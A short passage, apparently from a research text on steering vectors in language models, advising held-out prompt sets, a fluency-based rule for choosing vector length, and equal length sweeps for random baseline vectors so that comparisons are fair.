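The remedy is again to choose each vector's length and write its description using one set of prompts, then test both unchanged on another set. Wu and colleagues did this for the length in their benchmark of supervised methods. A researcher can also choose the length by a rule that ignores the behavior, such as taking the greatest length at which 90% of the replies are still fluent. This leaves less room to keep trying lengths until something looks meaningful.

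Random vectors need the same sweep over lengths as the learned ones. If each learned vector is judged at the best of eight lengths and each random vector is tested at only one, the learned vectors will seem better even if the search has found nothing. When both get the same sweep, the share of random vectors that pass shows how much of the yield comes from the sweep itself.
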